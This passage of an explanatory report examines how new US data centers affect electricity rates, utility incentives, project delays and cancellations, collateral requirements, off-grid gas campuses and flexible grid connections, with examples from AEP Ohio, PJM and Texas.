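- **Spare capacity:** If the existing grid has room, the utility spends little to connect the customer and can use its payments to cover costs that others already bear. If the grid is full, the utility has to add equipment, which may cost more per megawatt than what it already has.
- **Whether the demand arrives:** Rates can rise if the utility builds for a customer that opens late, uses less than promised or never comes.
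- **Rules on payment:** Minimum bills, collateral and payments for new equipment can make the customer cover more of the cost.

Who pays also depends on the type of market. Where customers have no long-term price protection, as in PJM, a new data center can raise what they pay for capacity. A region can also spread some costs and risks among several utilities.

The 6% and 9% figures apply to particular scenarios, not to the likely effect of an average data center. They do show that a state would be wrong to assume that data centers always raise rates or always lower them. Much of the outcome depends on decisions that utilities and regulators can make before construction starts.

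Brattle's *The Untapped Grid* (2026) showed the value of spare capacity in an earlier, simpler model. *Flexible Interconnections for Large Loads* (Lam, 2026) describes a hypothetical utility with 3,000 MW of peak demand that adds 1,000 MW of new load, half of it from large customers such as data centers. If the utility serves all the new load with conventional new equipment, rates rise by 1.4%. If half of the large customers' demand is flexible, and the utility also uses batteries and other local resources to free up capacity, rates fall by 3.4%. The model leaves out special rates that could make data centers pay more, so a good tariff might prevent the 1.4% increase.

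#### What has happened to rates so far

Studies of actual prices disagree. EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026) found that data centers modestly lowered average US retail rates between 2015 and 2024, and that doubling data center capacity reduced residential prices by roughly 4%. EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from utilities, tried to account for the possibility that data centers had chosen places where power was already cheap.

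By contrast, a working paper by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40 at the utilities studied, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay $17 more a year.

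Both results may be right, because EPRI's period includes several years when many utilities had spare capacity and demand barely grew, while the other study concentrates on years when supply became tighter. If so, the older savings are a poor guide to the effect of the next 100 GW. The studies also cover different utilities and use different methods, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

Researchers at Cornell estimated that data center growth caused $8.25 billion of grid infrastructure costs in 2025, of which data centers paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Residents bore most of the remaining $5.13 billion. This suggests that under older ways of sharing costs, data centers pay far less than the costs they cause. The estimate doesn't show how well the new tariffs work, because many had barely taken effect by 2025.

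### Do utilities profit from building too much?

In the $500 million example, suppose shareholders provide half the money and earn 10%, while lenders provide the other half and earn 4%, which gives the 7% average return used above. Shareholders would receive $25 million in the first year whether 1,000 MW arrived or only 400 MW, as long as the commission let the utility recover the full cost from someone.

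Suppose the utility could free up the same capacity by adding $50 million of equipment to its existing lines. Customers would save a great deal, but shareholders would earn only $2.5 million. Energy Central's *How Better Utilization of the Power System Can Improve Energy Affordability* draws on Brattle's findings to give a similar warning that regulators may need to change utilities' incentives, which reward spending more than they reward better use of existing equipment.

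Investor-owned utilities plan to invest about $1.1 trillion from 2025 to 2029, up from $765 billion in the previous five years, according to Certrec's *In an Era of Rising Rates, Policies to Strengthen Power System Flexibility*. The 44% increase isn't all due to data centers, because utilities also have to replace old equipment and prepare for growth in demand from factories and electric vehicles.

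AEP uses the demand forecast it sends to PJM in its own financial forecasts and budgets. This shows that AEP takes the forecast seriously, but it isn't an independent check, because a higher forecast can justify more construction, which can raise AEP's profits.

Utilities can also gain from growth through the way they calculate rates. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, argues that some utilities combine updated costs with older, lower sales figures. Suppose a utility's annual costs rise from $1 billion to $1.05 billion and its sales grow from 10 million to 11 million megawatt-hours. The average rate should fall from $100 to about $95 per megawatt-hour. If the utility divides the new costs by the old sales, the rate rises to $105, and the utility collects $105 million more than its costs. Customers then pay more even though the new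 demand arrived.

David Pomerantz, who runs a utility watchdog group, thinks data centers could lower rates but expects utilities to oppose reforms that threaten their profits. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites Alabama Power, which said its data center contracts would protect other customers but blacked out every important term in the copies it filed. As a result, the public can't check whether the minimum bills are large enough. The secrecy doesn't prove that the contracts are bad, but a utility with a financial interest in signing them should have to provide evidence that they protect other customers.

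Utilities reply that large customers help pay for a grid that everyone needs. The California utility PG&E says each additional gigawatt of data center demand could save its customers roughly 1% to 2% on their monthly bills in the long term, according to a memo by the data center company CloudHQ. The memo also cites Jason Shaw, chairman of Georgia's utility commission, who said revenue from large customers helped the state freeze Georgia Power's base rates for several years.

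These examples are plausible and consistent with Brattle's finding that growth can lower rates. But PG&E's savings depend on the gigawatt of demand arriving and on the cost of connecting it, and other charges on a bill can still rise during a freeze in base rates. Neither example addresses the concern that a utility can earn a return on equipment nobody uses.

The reply is stronger when applied to profits in general. In Brattle's model, better use of the grid lowered rates by 3.4% and still increased the utility's earnings by 23%, because the utility served much more demand. Utilities can therefore make money without overbuilding, but they may make more by building conventional equipment. Commissions could reduce that incentive by letting utilities keep part of the savings from cheaper alternatives. Commissions could also make shareholders bear part of the cost when a utility builds for customers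 that haven't signed contracts.

#### The capacity at risk after the midterms

The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated in November 2026 that 191 GW of planned data center capacity faced new risk after the midterm elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Wilden reports in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (2026) that a slowdown could also hurt utilities and other companies that have invested in expected growth.

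The 191 GW is about three times what US data centers drew from the grid in 2025, but it isn't a forecast of cancellations, because some of these projects will survive and others probably had little chance before the election. In *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026), James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, said that developers' speculation had inflated queues across the country, especially in ERCOT. His statement is more credible because Vistra owns power plants and would benefit if investors expected higher demand.

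Canceling a project costs ratepayers little if the utility hasn't started building for it. The greater risk is a project that is real enough for the utility to order equipment but could still be canceled if the politics change. The consequences would also differ by state. AEP Ohio owns no power plants, so a canceled data center there would mostly leave unused wires. Georgia Power also builds power plants, so its customers could be left paying for unused plants as well as wires.

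## Are half of planned data centers delayed, stalled or canceled?

About half of the large data centers that developers announced for 2026 probably won't open that year, but developers appear to have canceled far fewer. TechRadar's claim that 50% of planned projects are being "delayed, stalled, or canceled" most likely comes from a forecast that some of the data centers due in a single year would open late.

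That forecast covered 16 GW of data centers worldwide, while US utilities have requests for more than 700 GW. Most of those requests have no realistic opening date, so the 50% figure doesn't measure how much of a utility's queue is speculative.

### Where the figure came from

The forecast came from Sightline Climate, a company that sells data on energy projects to utilities and investors. Its *Data center outlook* of 24 February 2026 (Wang, 2026) counted 777 data centers above 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Sightline saw no sign of construction on the other 11 GW, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

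Wang reported that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 had been delayed, and that another 10% of projects had pushed back their opening dates without much notice. She concluded that it "wouldn't be surprising" if 30% to 50% of the 2026 capacity was late.

Sightline was forecasting delays. It knew of only nine canceled projects, according to Axios. If all nine were among the 777, developers had canceled about 1% of the list. But the forecast was easy to misread because its title said that half of the 2026 pipeline "may not materialize."

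The forecast was also milder than Sightline's construction figures suggest. In February, Sightline saw no construction on 11 of the 16 GW, or 69%, yet it expected only 30% to 50% of the capacity to be late. With ten months of 2026 left, a data center that hadn't broken ground would miss the year even if it took only 12 months to build. Even if half the capacity were late, 8 GW would open on time, including at least 3 GW with no visible construction in February. Sightline may have expected some developers to build unusually fast, or suspected that it had missed some construction sites.

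Even in the worst case in this range, 2026 would be a record year. Nearly 6 GW of data centers opened in 2025, the current record, and Axios reported that Sightline expected 2026 to beat it. If half of the 16 GW opened on time, the total would be 8 GW, about a third more than in 2025.

### How a delay became a cancellation

On 1 April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about America's dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported that about 12 GW of US data center capacity was due in 2026 and that only a third of it was under construction. Semafor summarized Bloomberg's finding by writing that nearly half of the year's projects were "expected to be delayed or canceled."

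Other outlets then dropped the word "expected." Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that half of planned US data centers "have been" delayed or canceled, although its article called this a projection. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, wrote that half "are being delayed or canceled." Tech4Gamers left out delays in its headline, "50% Of The AI Data Centers In The US Are Cancelled."

The region and the year also changed. TechSpot presented Sightline's worldwide figures of 140 projects and 16 GW as American. By the end of August, *Half of US data center pipeline is stalled* (Raman, 2026) had extended the risk to all planned US data centers, whatever year they were due. Dropping the year makes a large difference, because half of the 16 GW due in 2026 is 8 GW, while half of the 190 GW in Sightline's whole database is 95 GW.

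The February numbers also kept reappearing as news. In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed them to a "recent" outlook from Currence, Sightline's new name. On 19 October, the website of WSOC TV, a North Carolina television station, carried an article by ProLift, a crane and rigging company. *Tech companies need more data centers* (WSOC TV, 2026) again described the 16 GW as American and said 30% to 50% of it faced "severe operational delays or outright cancellation." TechRadar published its headline two days later.

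### Did TechRadar have a newer source?

Amir's headline doesn't name a source for the 50%. The Bloomberg article is the most likely origin, because TechRadar had already run a version of that claim in April, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. But at least four other estimates come out near half:

| Estimate | Reported by | Projects covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies, an investment bank, June 2026 | WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026) | 24 GW planned for the US in 2026 | 12 GW was not under construction |
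| Goldman Sachs, by September 2026 | Martucci | Planned data center capacity | Only 50% to 60% will come online |
| Currence, by October 2026 | Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* | Large projects announced for 2026 | Half had yet to break ground |
| Uptime Institute, a data center research group | TechRepublic's *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* | Planned data centers | Half won't be built or will take longer than many expect |

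Uptime's estimate is the closest to TechRadar's wording. Uptime analyst John O'Brien told TechRepublic that many proposals above 100 MW had moved quickly, while a similar number had made little progress or stalled since they were announced. But a project originally planned to open in 2030 or later can make little progress for a year without being late.

The estimates from Jefferies and Currence support the claim that about half of what developers announced for 2026 won't open that year. But none of the four estimates shows that half of planned projects are already late, stalled or canceled, because Jefferies and Currence counted projects that hadn't started construction, and Goldman and Uptime made predictions.

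### SemiAnalysis's objection

In SemiAnalysis's 18 June rebuttal, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that Sightline had undercounted construction and included too many projects that were never likely to open in 2026.

They wrote that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction for their own use in the US, not counting other developers' projects. They concluded that Sightline probably tracked large, publicly announced projects, which include many speculative campuses from inexperienced developers. A hyperscaler building on its own land without a public announcement would be easy to miss.

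Other evidence supports them on this point. Jefferies found that 12 GW due to open in 2026 was under construction in June, about three times the US figure Bloomberg took from Sightline. The real estate company CBRE (2026) counted 7,481 MW under construction in the eight main North American markets in the first half of the year. Projects that broke ground in the spring may explain some of the gap, and some of the capacity CBRE counted may not open until 2027. Still, it would be surprising if only 4 or 5 GW had been under construction in February.

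The other objection concerns opening dates. A company called Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW would open in 2026. SemiAnalysis found no further news of the project and no sign of construction in satellite images. A database that uses the company's date will eventually count those 300 MW as delayed. SemiAnalysis expects projects like this to open in 2028 or later, so its forecast doesn't change when they miss 2026.

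This helps explain how both firms could be right. If developers announce 10 GW for 2026 and only 5 GW opens, half of the capacity is late by the developers' dates. A forecaster who expected 5 GW from the start would see no delay.

SemiAnalysis also cited the stability of its own forecast as evidence. Over six months, its estimate of the capacity that hyperscalers would have in their own North American data centers at the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its estimate for data centers that developers rent out changed by less than 5%. This suggests there was no sudden wave of cancellations among the projects it took seriously. But a stable forecast can still be wrong, and early projects can offset late ones in the total.

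The hyperscalers' own sites are also the safest part of the market, because hyperscalers have money, experience and a guaranteed user for the building. A 1% change there is weak evidence about start-ups, which utilities worry about most.

Both firms have a commercial interest in this dispute. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database and used the rebuttal to advertise it. It also dismissed Sightline's numbers as careless work by AI coding tools, without showing how Sightline produced them. Sightline has clients such as Southern Company and NextEra, and it used the same forecast to launch a newsletter for the power industry.

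Sightline doesn't appear to have answered the rebuttal publicly. Its February figures were unchanged when Patrizio reported them five weeks later. When the company changed its name to Currence, it made a bolder claim about a different group of projects. *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, in its newsletter CTVC, said that roughly half of all announced US capacity "will never get built."

SemiAnalysis might agree with that, since it considers most of the demand in the Texas queue phantom. Wood Mackenzie's data also support it. Only 33% of the 241 GW that developers had disclosed by the end of 2025 was under active development, according to CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). The firms mainly disagree about whether to count a project as delayed when it misses a 2026 opening that was never likely.

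### What a real delay looks like

SemiAnalysis accepts that some serious projects are late. One is the Nebius campus in New Jersey, which had about a quarter of its promised power in mid-December 2025. Its developer, DataOne, had planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast for the industry.

Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI's Stargate program, has a more serious problem with its air permits. It was publicly scheduled to start operating in late 2026. The developer, STACK Infrastructure, planned to power it with two sets of gas turbines instead of the grid. STACK asked for permits that limited each set to just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators found that one set could emit up to 521 tons a year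 and the other up to 388.

In April 2026, Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells that would emit much less. But they still needed gas, and the state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In May, FERC began a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power to 2029, while Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

By October, Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, claiming that events outside its control excused it from some obligations. Bryant reported that Oracle still insisted Project Jupiter was on track. The project had a wealthy tenant and plenty of money, so it would have passed most tests for speculative projects, but it ran into trouble because of an air permit and a pipeline.

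### Projects, gigawatts and dollars

Another widely quoted count comes from Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks opposition to data centers. In the first three months of 2026, developers or officials delayed or canceled at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion, according to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026). One was a 250 MW campus in Wake County, North Carolina. After residents protested, the developer withdrew its applications and blamed changes to the zoning rules.

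The count of 75 projects is better evidence of trouble than a forecast, because each project had an actual setback. But it doesn't show what share of all planned projects had one. If all 75 were on Sightline's list of 777, they would make up just under 10% of it. Some may be too small or too new to be on the list, and the firm that counted the 75 looks for projects that face opposition, so its sample isn't typical.

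The dollar total is also hard to convert into gigawatts. At Reuters' figure of $12 million per megawatt for construction, $130 billion would build almost 11 GW. Bryant notes that a gigawatt of computing capacity can cost tens of billions of dollars, including the computers. At $40 billion per gigawatt, $130 billion would buy about 3 GW.

A made-up example shows how much the shares can differ. Suppose developers plan nine 100 MW data centers for this year, plus the first 300 MW of a 2,100 MW campus, and only the campus is late. The campus developer announces a cost of $40 million per megawatt, including computers, while the others announce $12 million per megawatt for construction alone.

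| Measure | Total | Late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Capacity due this year | 1,200 MW | 300 MW | 25% |
| Capacity when complete | 3,000 MW | 2,100 MW | 70% |
| Announced cost | $94.8 billion | $84 billion | 89% |

A journalist could accurately report any of these shares. However, Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that confused one year's planned capacity with that of the full campus. Cloudburst planned to open only 50 MW of its 1.2 GW Texas campus in 2026, but these estimates had all 1.2 GW opening that year. Such an estimate would overstate the delayed capacity by a factor of 24.

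Sources differ on what Sightline's 26% figure for 2025 measures. Wang gives it as the share of capacity that was delayed, while Latitude Media gives it as the share of 110 projects. Both could be true, but only if the delayed projects were about the same average size as the rest.

Counts from different periods can also look alike by coincidence. According to *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026), Goldman Sachs reported in October that 86 projects had been canceled or significantly delayed since January, 76 of them because of local opposition. Data Center Watch had already counted 75 by the end of March. Opposition didn't fade after March, so Goldman probably used a stricter definition or a different list of projects.

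### How much has opened in 2026?

There is no final count yet because the year isn't over. Sightline's forecast will be right if between 8 and 11.2 GW of its 16 GW opens by the end of December.

Currence's October finding suggests that the result will be near the bottom of that range or below it. If half of the large projects announced for 2026 hadn't broken ground by October, that half can't open on time, and some of the projects under construction will also be late. But the finding is a share of projects, so the share of capacity that hadn't broken ground could be higher or lower. If Currence still misses construction sites, as SemiAnalysis argues, the true share of projects that hadn't broken ground is below half.

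Jefferies' total is higher than Sightline's. If developers finish all 12 GW that was under construction in June, the US alone will open twice as much capacity as Sightline counted worldwide in 2025. They probably won't finish all of it, and Jefferies may include smaller data centers that Sightline leaves out.

Electricity demand is another check. In May, S&P Global (2026) predicted that data centers in Texas would draw 13.5 GW from the grid in 2026, up 35.9%, or about 3.6 GW. It also predicted growth of at least 1.8 GW in Ohio, 1.2 GW in Iowa, 1.1 GW in Georgia and 0.8 GW in Indiana. Together, the five states would add more than 8 GW. Part of that growth would come from older data centers that are still filling up, and S&P made the forecast before Texas stopped approving new connections.

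The Texas halt has since added a delay that nobody could have predicted in February, though only part of the 6.6 GW planned at the 17 nearly finished projects was due in 2026.

The evidence points to a record year for new data centers, with about half of the announced projects running late. Utilities should be cautious about taking the delays as a sign that demand is falling. According to CBRE, construction in the main markets grew 24.8% in the first half of 2026, and customers had already leased more than 80% of the space being built.

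### Which causes of delay can proof requirements affect?

Data centers open late for many reasons, and asking developers for proof helps with only some of them.

Before 2020, a large transformer took 24 to 30 months to arrive. It can now take up to five years, according to The Standard. Manufacturers increasingly give places in line to buyers who pay in advance, which favors rich companies. A utility can use a developer's deposit to order its own transformers sooner, though the deposit won't make the factory work faster. The utility can also ask for proof that the developer has ordered equipment, to check whether the data center's opening date is realistic.

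Bryant reports that Morgan Stanley expects US data center developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they would need to run the chips it expects companies to sell. Requiring developers to prove their projects are real can help by removing requests that take up engineers' time and grid capacity, but it can't make up for a missing power line. Even after AEP Ohio cut its queue by more than half, the remaining developers had to wait until at least late 2031.

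**Labor.** Some top electricians now earn $750,000 a year, according to Bryant. A tariff can't relieve the shortage of electricians, so a utility can only plan for it by assuming that many projects will open later than their developers promise.

**Inexperience.** BloombergNEF estimates that first-time developers account for almost half of planned US capacity. SB Energy, backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, has 8.8 GW of contracted projects but no data center in operation. Credit checks and collateral are unlikely to stop a new developer with such a backer. Established developers can also miss deadlines. QTS had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024, and about a quarter of it was still under construction after missing a deadline at the end of 2025, according to Latitude Media.

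**Permits and local opposition.** Data Center Watch counted 833 active opposition groups, up from 396 three months earlier. Knuhtsen and colleagues thought in June that opponents mostly stopped projects that existed only on paper. They pointed out that four Indiana counties that had banned new data centers had none, and that developers planned less than 5 MW in Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban.

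That view looks weaker now. By August, CBRE considered community relations a constraint "on par with power procurement," according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. Goldman linked 76 of the 86 troubled projects in its count to local opposition. By then, New York's legislature had also passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers.

A utility can't settle a zoning dispute, but it can refuse to reserve power for a project until the developer has its permits. If the county denies them, the capacity is still available to other customers. Disclosure rules might also prevent a few disputes. In Michigan, developers dropped a $1 billion project that a local official linked to Meta, after months of protests over water, electricity and the secrecy of the plans. Naming the company earlier would have addressed the complaint about secrecy, though it might have given opponents more time to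 organize.

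## Do the requirements turn away real projects or send them off the grid?

Some sound projects probably drop out because their developers can't set aside enough cash, but nobody has published a count. The biggest AI companies can meet almost any financial condition. Some of them are planning their own power plants anyway, mainly because a grid connection takes too long.

### A test of seriousness or of wealth?

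The main objection to collateral is that it measures a developer's wealth as well as its seriousness. AEP Ohio exempts companies with high credit ratings and a lot of cash, so a hyperscaler may post nothing for a 100 MW data center, while a smaller developer would post about $38 million for the same project. If the smaller developer posts a letter of credit that its bank requires it to back with cash, and its investors could earn 12% elsewhere, the collateral costs it about $4.6 million a year.

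In the earlier example, a place in line was worth $4 million to a company with a 20% chance of using it and $18 million to one with a 90% chance. If the hyperscaler is the first company and the small developer is the second, the collateral costs the hyperscaler nothing, and only the developer, which is more likely to build, bears the cost.

The long contract partly corrects this. A hyperscaler that signed and never opened would owe about $101 million, so it wouldn't sign if it had an 80% chance of never opening. The small developer has a 10% chance of losing its $38 million, an expected loss of $3.8 million. After subtracting that loss, its place is still worth about $14 million, enough to cover the cost of tying up its cash for three years. But AEP Ohio told developers to expect a wait of about six years, so if the collateral were due at signing, the small developer would have to drop out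 too.

A utility could reduce this problem by asking for less collateral at first and more when it orders equipment. If the small developer posted a tenth of the amount for the first four years and the full amount for the last two, posting the cash would cost it about $11 million over the six years, and it could afford to stay.

AEP Ohio lets a sponsor co-sign for a developer, which helps if the developer's tenant or investor has strong credit. It helps less if the developer plans to rent to young AI companies, which may have no credit rating.

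#### Who would carry the risk instead?

The counterargument is that waiving the collateral can shift the risk to other customers. A developer that owns little besides the project can't pay $101 million if the project fails. Collateral of $38 million would limit the unpaid amount to $63 million. Without it, the full $101 million could go unpaid, and other customers might have to cover much of the loss, even though they would have no share in the profits if the project succeeded.

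The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) similarly urges PJM to make large new users pay for the power plants and other infrastructure they need.

The collateral is also small compared with the cost of the building. At $12 million per megawatt, a 100 MW data center costs $1.2 billion to build, so $38 million in collateral is about 3% of that. A developer that can finance the building can usually find another 3%, but it may need the money years before a lender or tenant commits any. That is a good reason to change when collateral is due, but not to waive it.

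#### What is known about who left

Adam Robinson, an analyst at the energy research company Enverus, told pv magazine USA it was "safe to assume" that the developers of the projects that left AEP Ohio's queue couldn't afford the collateral. He said they therefore probably couldn't have afforded a data center either.

That is an inference, and the timing doesn't fit it well. Most of the requests that dropped out had done so by September 2025, before any collateral was due. At that point, a hyperscaler with a duplicate request had as much reason to leave as a developer short of cash, and AEP Ohio's totals don't distinguish between the two.

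Newer companies seem riskier. Wang, the Sightline analyst, found that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer companies, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. This gives utilities some reason to ask newcomers for more security. But a late project can still open, and some newcomers may be late because they had trouble raising money.

AEP Ohio could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing, without naming anyone, how many of the developers who left had a signed tenant, how many had strong credit, and at what stage they withdrew.

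### Two gas-powered campuses in West Texas

A data center with on-site power gets at least some of its electricity from generators next to the building. Engineers call this "behind the meter" because the power doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Some of these sites, called hybrids, also use the grid, and others have no grid connection.

In August 2026, Amazon confirmed that it had bought a site in Pecos County, Texas, for an AI campus powered by natural gas, as Michael Thomas reported in *Scoop* (2026) for the research company Cleanview. The site, GW Ranch, has a permit for 35 turbines with a combined maximum output of 7.65 GW. At that size, the plant would be larger than any gas plant now operating in the US, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centers*.

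The campus itself would get a nominal 5 GW, according to the permit, rather than 7.65 GW, probably because a site without grid backup needs spare turbines. Until this year, Amazon had powered all its data centers from the grid.

Microsoft is planning a campus of about 2 GW near Pecos, 30 miles west of Amazon's site. Chevron (2026) announced that one of its subsidiaries would build a 2.67 GW gas plant there and sell Microsoft the power for 20 years. Chevron expects to deliver the first power in 2028.

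Both companies plan to connect to the grid eventually. Amazon says it designed its campus to move to grid service "as interconnection timelines allow." Microsoft's *Powering the next wave of AI* says the company expects to connect both the data center and the power plant to the grid over time.

#### Few projects, but nearly half the capacity

Wang reported that on-site and hybrid projects made up less than 10% of the 777 data centers on Sightline's February list but nearly half of the announced capacity. If they made up exactly 10% of the projects and half of the capacity, the 78 on-site and hybrid projects would average about 1,200 MW each, compared with about 136 MW for the other 699.

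A few enormous campuses account for this difference. One of them, a 7 GW project in New Mexico by New Era Energy & Digital, makes up almost 4% of the 190 GW on the list. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) also reports that the largest proposals are multi-gigawatt AI campuses that would generate their own power off the grid, while others would combine grid power with smaller on-site plants.

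The true share could be higher or lower, because nearly half of the projects on Sightline's list hadn't disclosed how they would get power. Cleanview's count is close, though, at nearly 60 on-site gas projects announced since the start of 2025, with a combined capacity of 90 GW.

### Do the requirements cause this, or does the wait?

The companies and most outside observers attribute the move to on-site power to the wait for a grid connection. Pomerantz, the utility watchdog, blames slow utilities and grid operators and says data center companies care about speed above all else. Semafor also linked the move to delays. The costs support this explanation, though companies have an obvious reason to prefer it to saying they didn't want to pay a minimum bill.

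If a finished 300 MW data center cost $3.6 billion to build and its owners expect an 8% return, a year without power costs them $288 million. Posting Dominion's full collateral of $450 million for the same project costs a company with good credit about $9 million a year, at the 2% bank fee used earlier. The owners could delay construction to match the grid's schedule, but they would give up a year of revenue.

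Leaving the grid doesn't free a company from long contracts either. Microsoft's agreement with Chevron lasts 20 years, while the longest initial term AEP Ohio requires is 12. Microsoft wouldn't have signed the agreement if it were trying to avoid commitments.

Both projects also began before Governor Abbott halted new connections in Texas, so the halt did not cause them. Microsoft and Chevron announced their agreement six weeks before it, and GW Ranch had its air permit in January. Satellite images showed workers clearing land at GW Ranch by 24 July, ten days before the governor's order. Senate Bill 6 was already law, but the $50,000 per megawatt that ERCOT asked of most Batch Zero projects would come to $250 million for a 5 GW campus, a small amount for Amazon.

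The requirements can still matter if they make the wait longer. A pause like the one in Texas gives even companies that would pass the audit a reason to consider on-site power. Good screening can shorten the wait, because engineers have fewer doubtful projects to study.

A small developer that can't post collateral probably won't go off the grid, because a power plant costs far more than the collateral. The developer could ask a company like Chevron to build the plant, but that company would want a customer it could trust to pay for decades. The small developer is more likely to sell the site or give up.

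#### Off-grid projects can be speculative too

An announcement of an off-grid campus may deserve even more doubt than a request to a utility, because no utility has asked for a study fee, collateral or a contract. Thomas expects some of the 90 GW will never be built, although a growing share of the projects have started construction or signed important tenants. Even Chevron hadn't made a final investment decision on its plant when it announced the deal, and expected to make one by the end of 2026.

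Off-grid projects face delays of their own. The efficient gas turbines best suited to running around the clock are in short supply worldwide, according to Pomerantz. Project Jupiter in New Mexico planned to avoid the grid, then had problems with its air permits and gas pipeline.

Utilities can't ignore off-grid campuses, because many may want to connect later. If Amazon's 5 GW and Microsoft's 2 GW of off-grid data centers all joined the Texas grid, their demand would equal about 8% of the grid's record. Their power plants might join at the same time and supply most of the power the data centers need, so a planner who counted only the data centers would build too much.

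#### Should data centers leave the grid?

The argument for off-grid power is that other customers take on less risk. Amazon says its plant "won't raise electricity costs for Texas families," and Microsoft says it is paying for the power supply itself. If either campus fails, no utility will have built a substation for it. But a private plant still competes with utilities for gas and turbines, which could raise other customers' bills.

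Pomerantz argues that off-grid gas is much worse for the climate than grid power. Gas provides about 40% of US electricity, but an off-grid gas campus would run entirely on gas unless its owner added other sources. He cites a BloombergNEF estimate that building every off-grid gas project now in development would raise the US power sector's emissions by 20% to 33%. Amazon's site alone has a permit to emit 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, more than any single source in the country emits now. Thomas notes that companies rarely emit as much as their permits allow.

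A data center that stays off the grid also doesn't help pay for the existing lines. Brattle's modeling suggests that such payments can lower other customers' rates where the grid has spare capacity. Pomerantz wants governments to offer data centers faster connections in return for terms that benefit other customers. This seems better than tightening the financial terms or letting the biggest users leave, but a utility can offer it only if it has a way to connect data centers faster.

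### Connecting sooner by accepting cuts

A flexible connection lets a data center get power before the utility finishes its upgrades. In return, the data center uses less power when the grid is under strain.

Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW. The customers already on it use 850 MW during the 50 busiest hours of the year and no more than 700 MW the rest of the time. A new 300 MW data center with firm service would push the peak to 1,150 MW, so the utility would have to upgrade the line first. With a flexible connection, the data center could open now and cut its demand in half for those 50 hours. It would lose about 0.3% of the electricity it would otherwise use that year.

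The same arrangement works less well for a second 300 MW data center on the line:

| Use by existing customers | Room left on the line | Cut needed with one data center | Cut needed with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 MW (50 busiest hours) | 150 MW | 150 MW | 450 MW |
| 700 MW (an ordinary busy hour) | 300 MW | None | 300 MW |
| 400 MW (a quiet night) | 600 MW | None | None |

With two data centers, the cuts would no longer be rare, and the companies would probably want the line upgraded.

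Proof that a project is real helps the utility decide whom to build for, but it doesn't add grid capacity. A flexible connection uses capacity that is already available for most of the year. It can also give the utility better evidence, by showing how much power the data center uses before the utility pays for the full upgrade. But a landowner without a tenant can request a flexible connection as easily as a firm one, so the utility still needs the other tests.

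The data center also has to be able to reduce its demand. It can switch to batteries or backup generators, or pause or move some of its computing. But some work can't wait, and diesel generators pollute the air nearby.

#### PJM's plan for a shortage of power plants

PJM is short of power plants as well as wires. In a January letter from its board, PJM (2026) chose an approach called "connect and manage" for large customers that don't bring new generation. That approach became the interim service that PJM proposed to FERC in August. Advanced Energy United's *Amid Unprecedented Demand Growth, PJM Readies Ambitious Response* called the approach an acknowledgment that PJM couldn't add capacity fast enough. The group, which represents clean energy companies, thought it was still unclear how well the plan would reward customers for being flexible.

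Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (2026) reports that the service would have covered sites of at least 50 MW that opened after 1 June 2027. If a 300 MW data center had paid for 200 MW of new generating capacity, PJM could have asked it to cut roughly the other 100 MW, but only when supplies were dangerously tight. PJM would have done this before calling on existing customers who had agreed to reduce their use. The data center could have received some compensation.

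To count, the capacity had to be new, and its owner generally had to offer it in PJM's auctions for ten years in a row. PJM also wanted to leave the uncovered 100 MW out of its auction forecasts, starting with the 2029–2030 delivery year. That would have directly addressed the problem of forecast data centers raising capacity prices for everyone.

FERC rejected the core of the plan in October and kept only two small parts, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). PJM can still cut data centers' power in some emergencies. During a heat wave in early July, it had approval to do so "as a last resort," DiGangi reported in *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (2026). On the evening of 2 July, PJM came close to ordering backup generators to run, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026).

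### The shortage that remains after screening

A project can pass every test and still have to wait, and the companies that signed AEP Ohio's contracts are waiting now. Across PJM, the demand that remains after screening is still growing faster than supply.

PJM reviewed utilities' requests for large customers and confirmed that data center demand could grow by up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030, according to its *Planning*. About 15 GW of power plants in the region have closed since 2022, and PJM's last two capacity auctions fell short of its reliability requirement by 6,623 MW and 6,831 MW.

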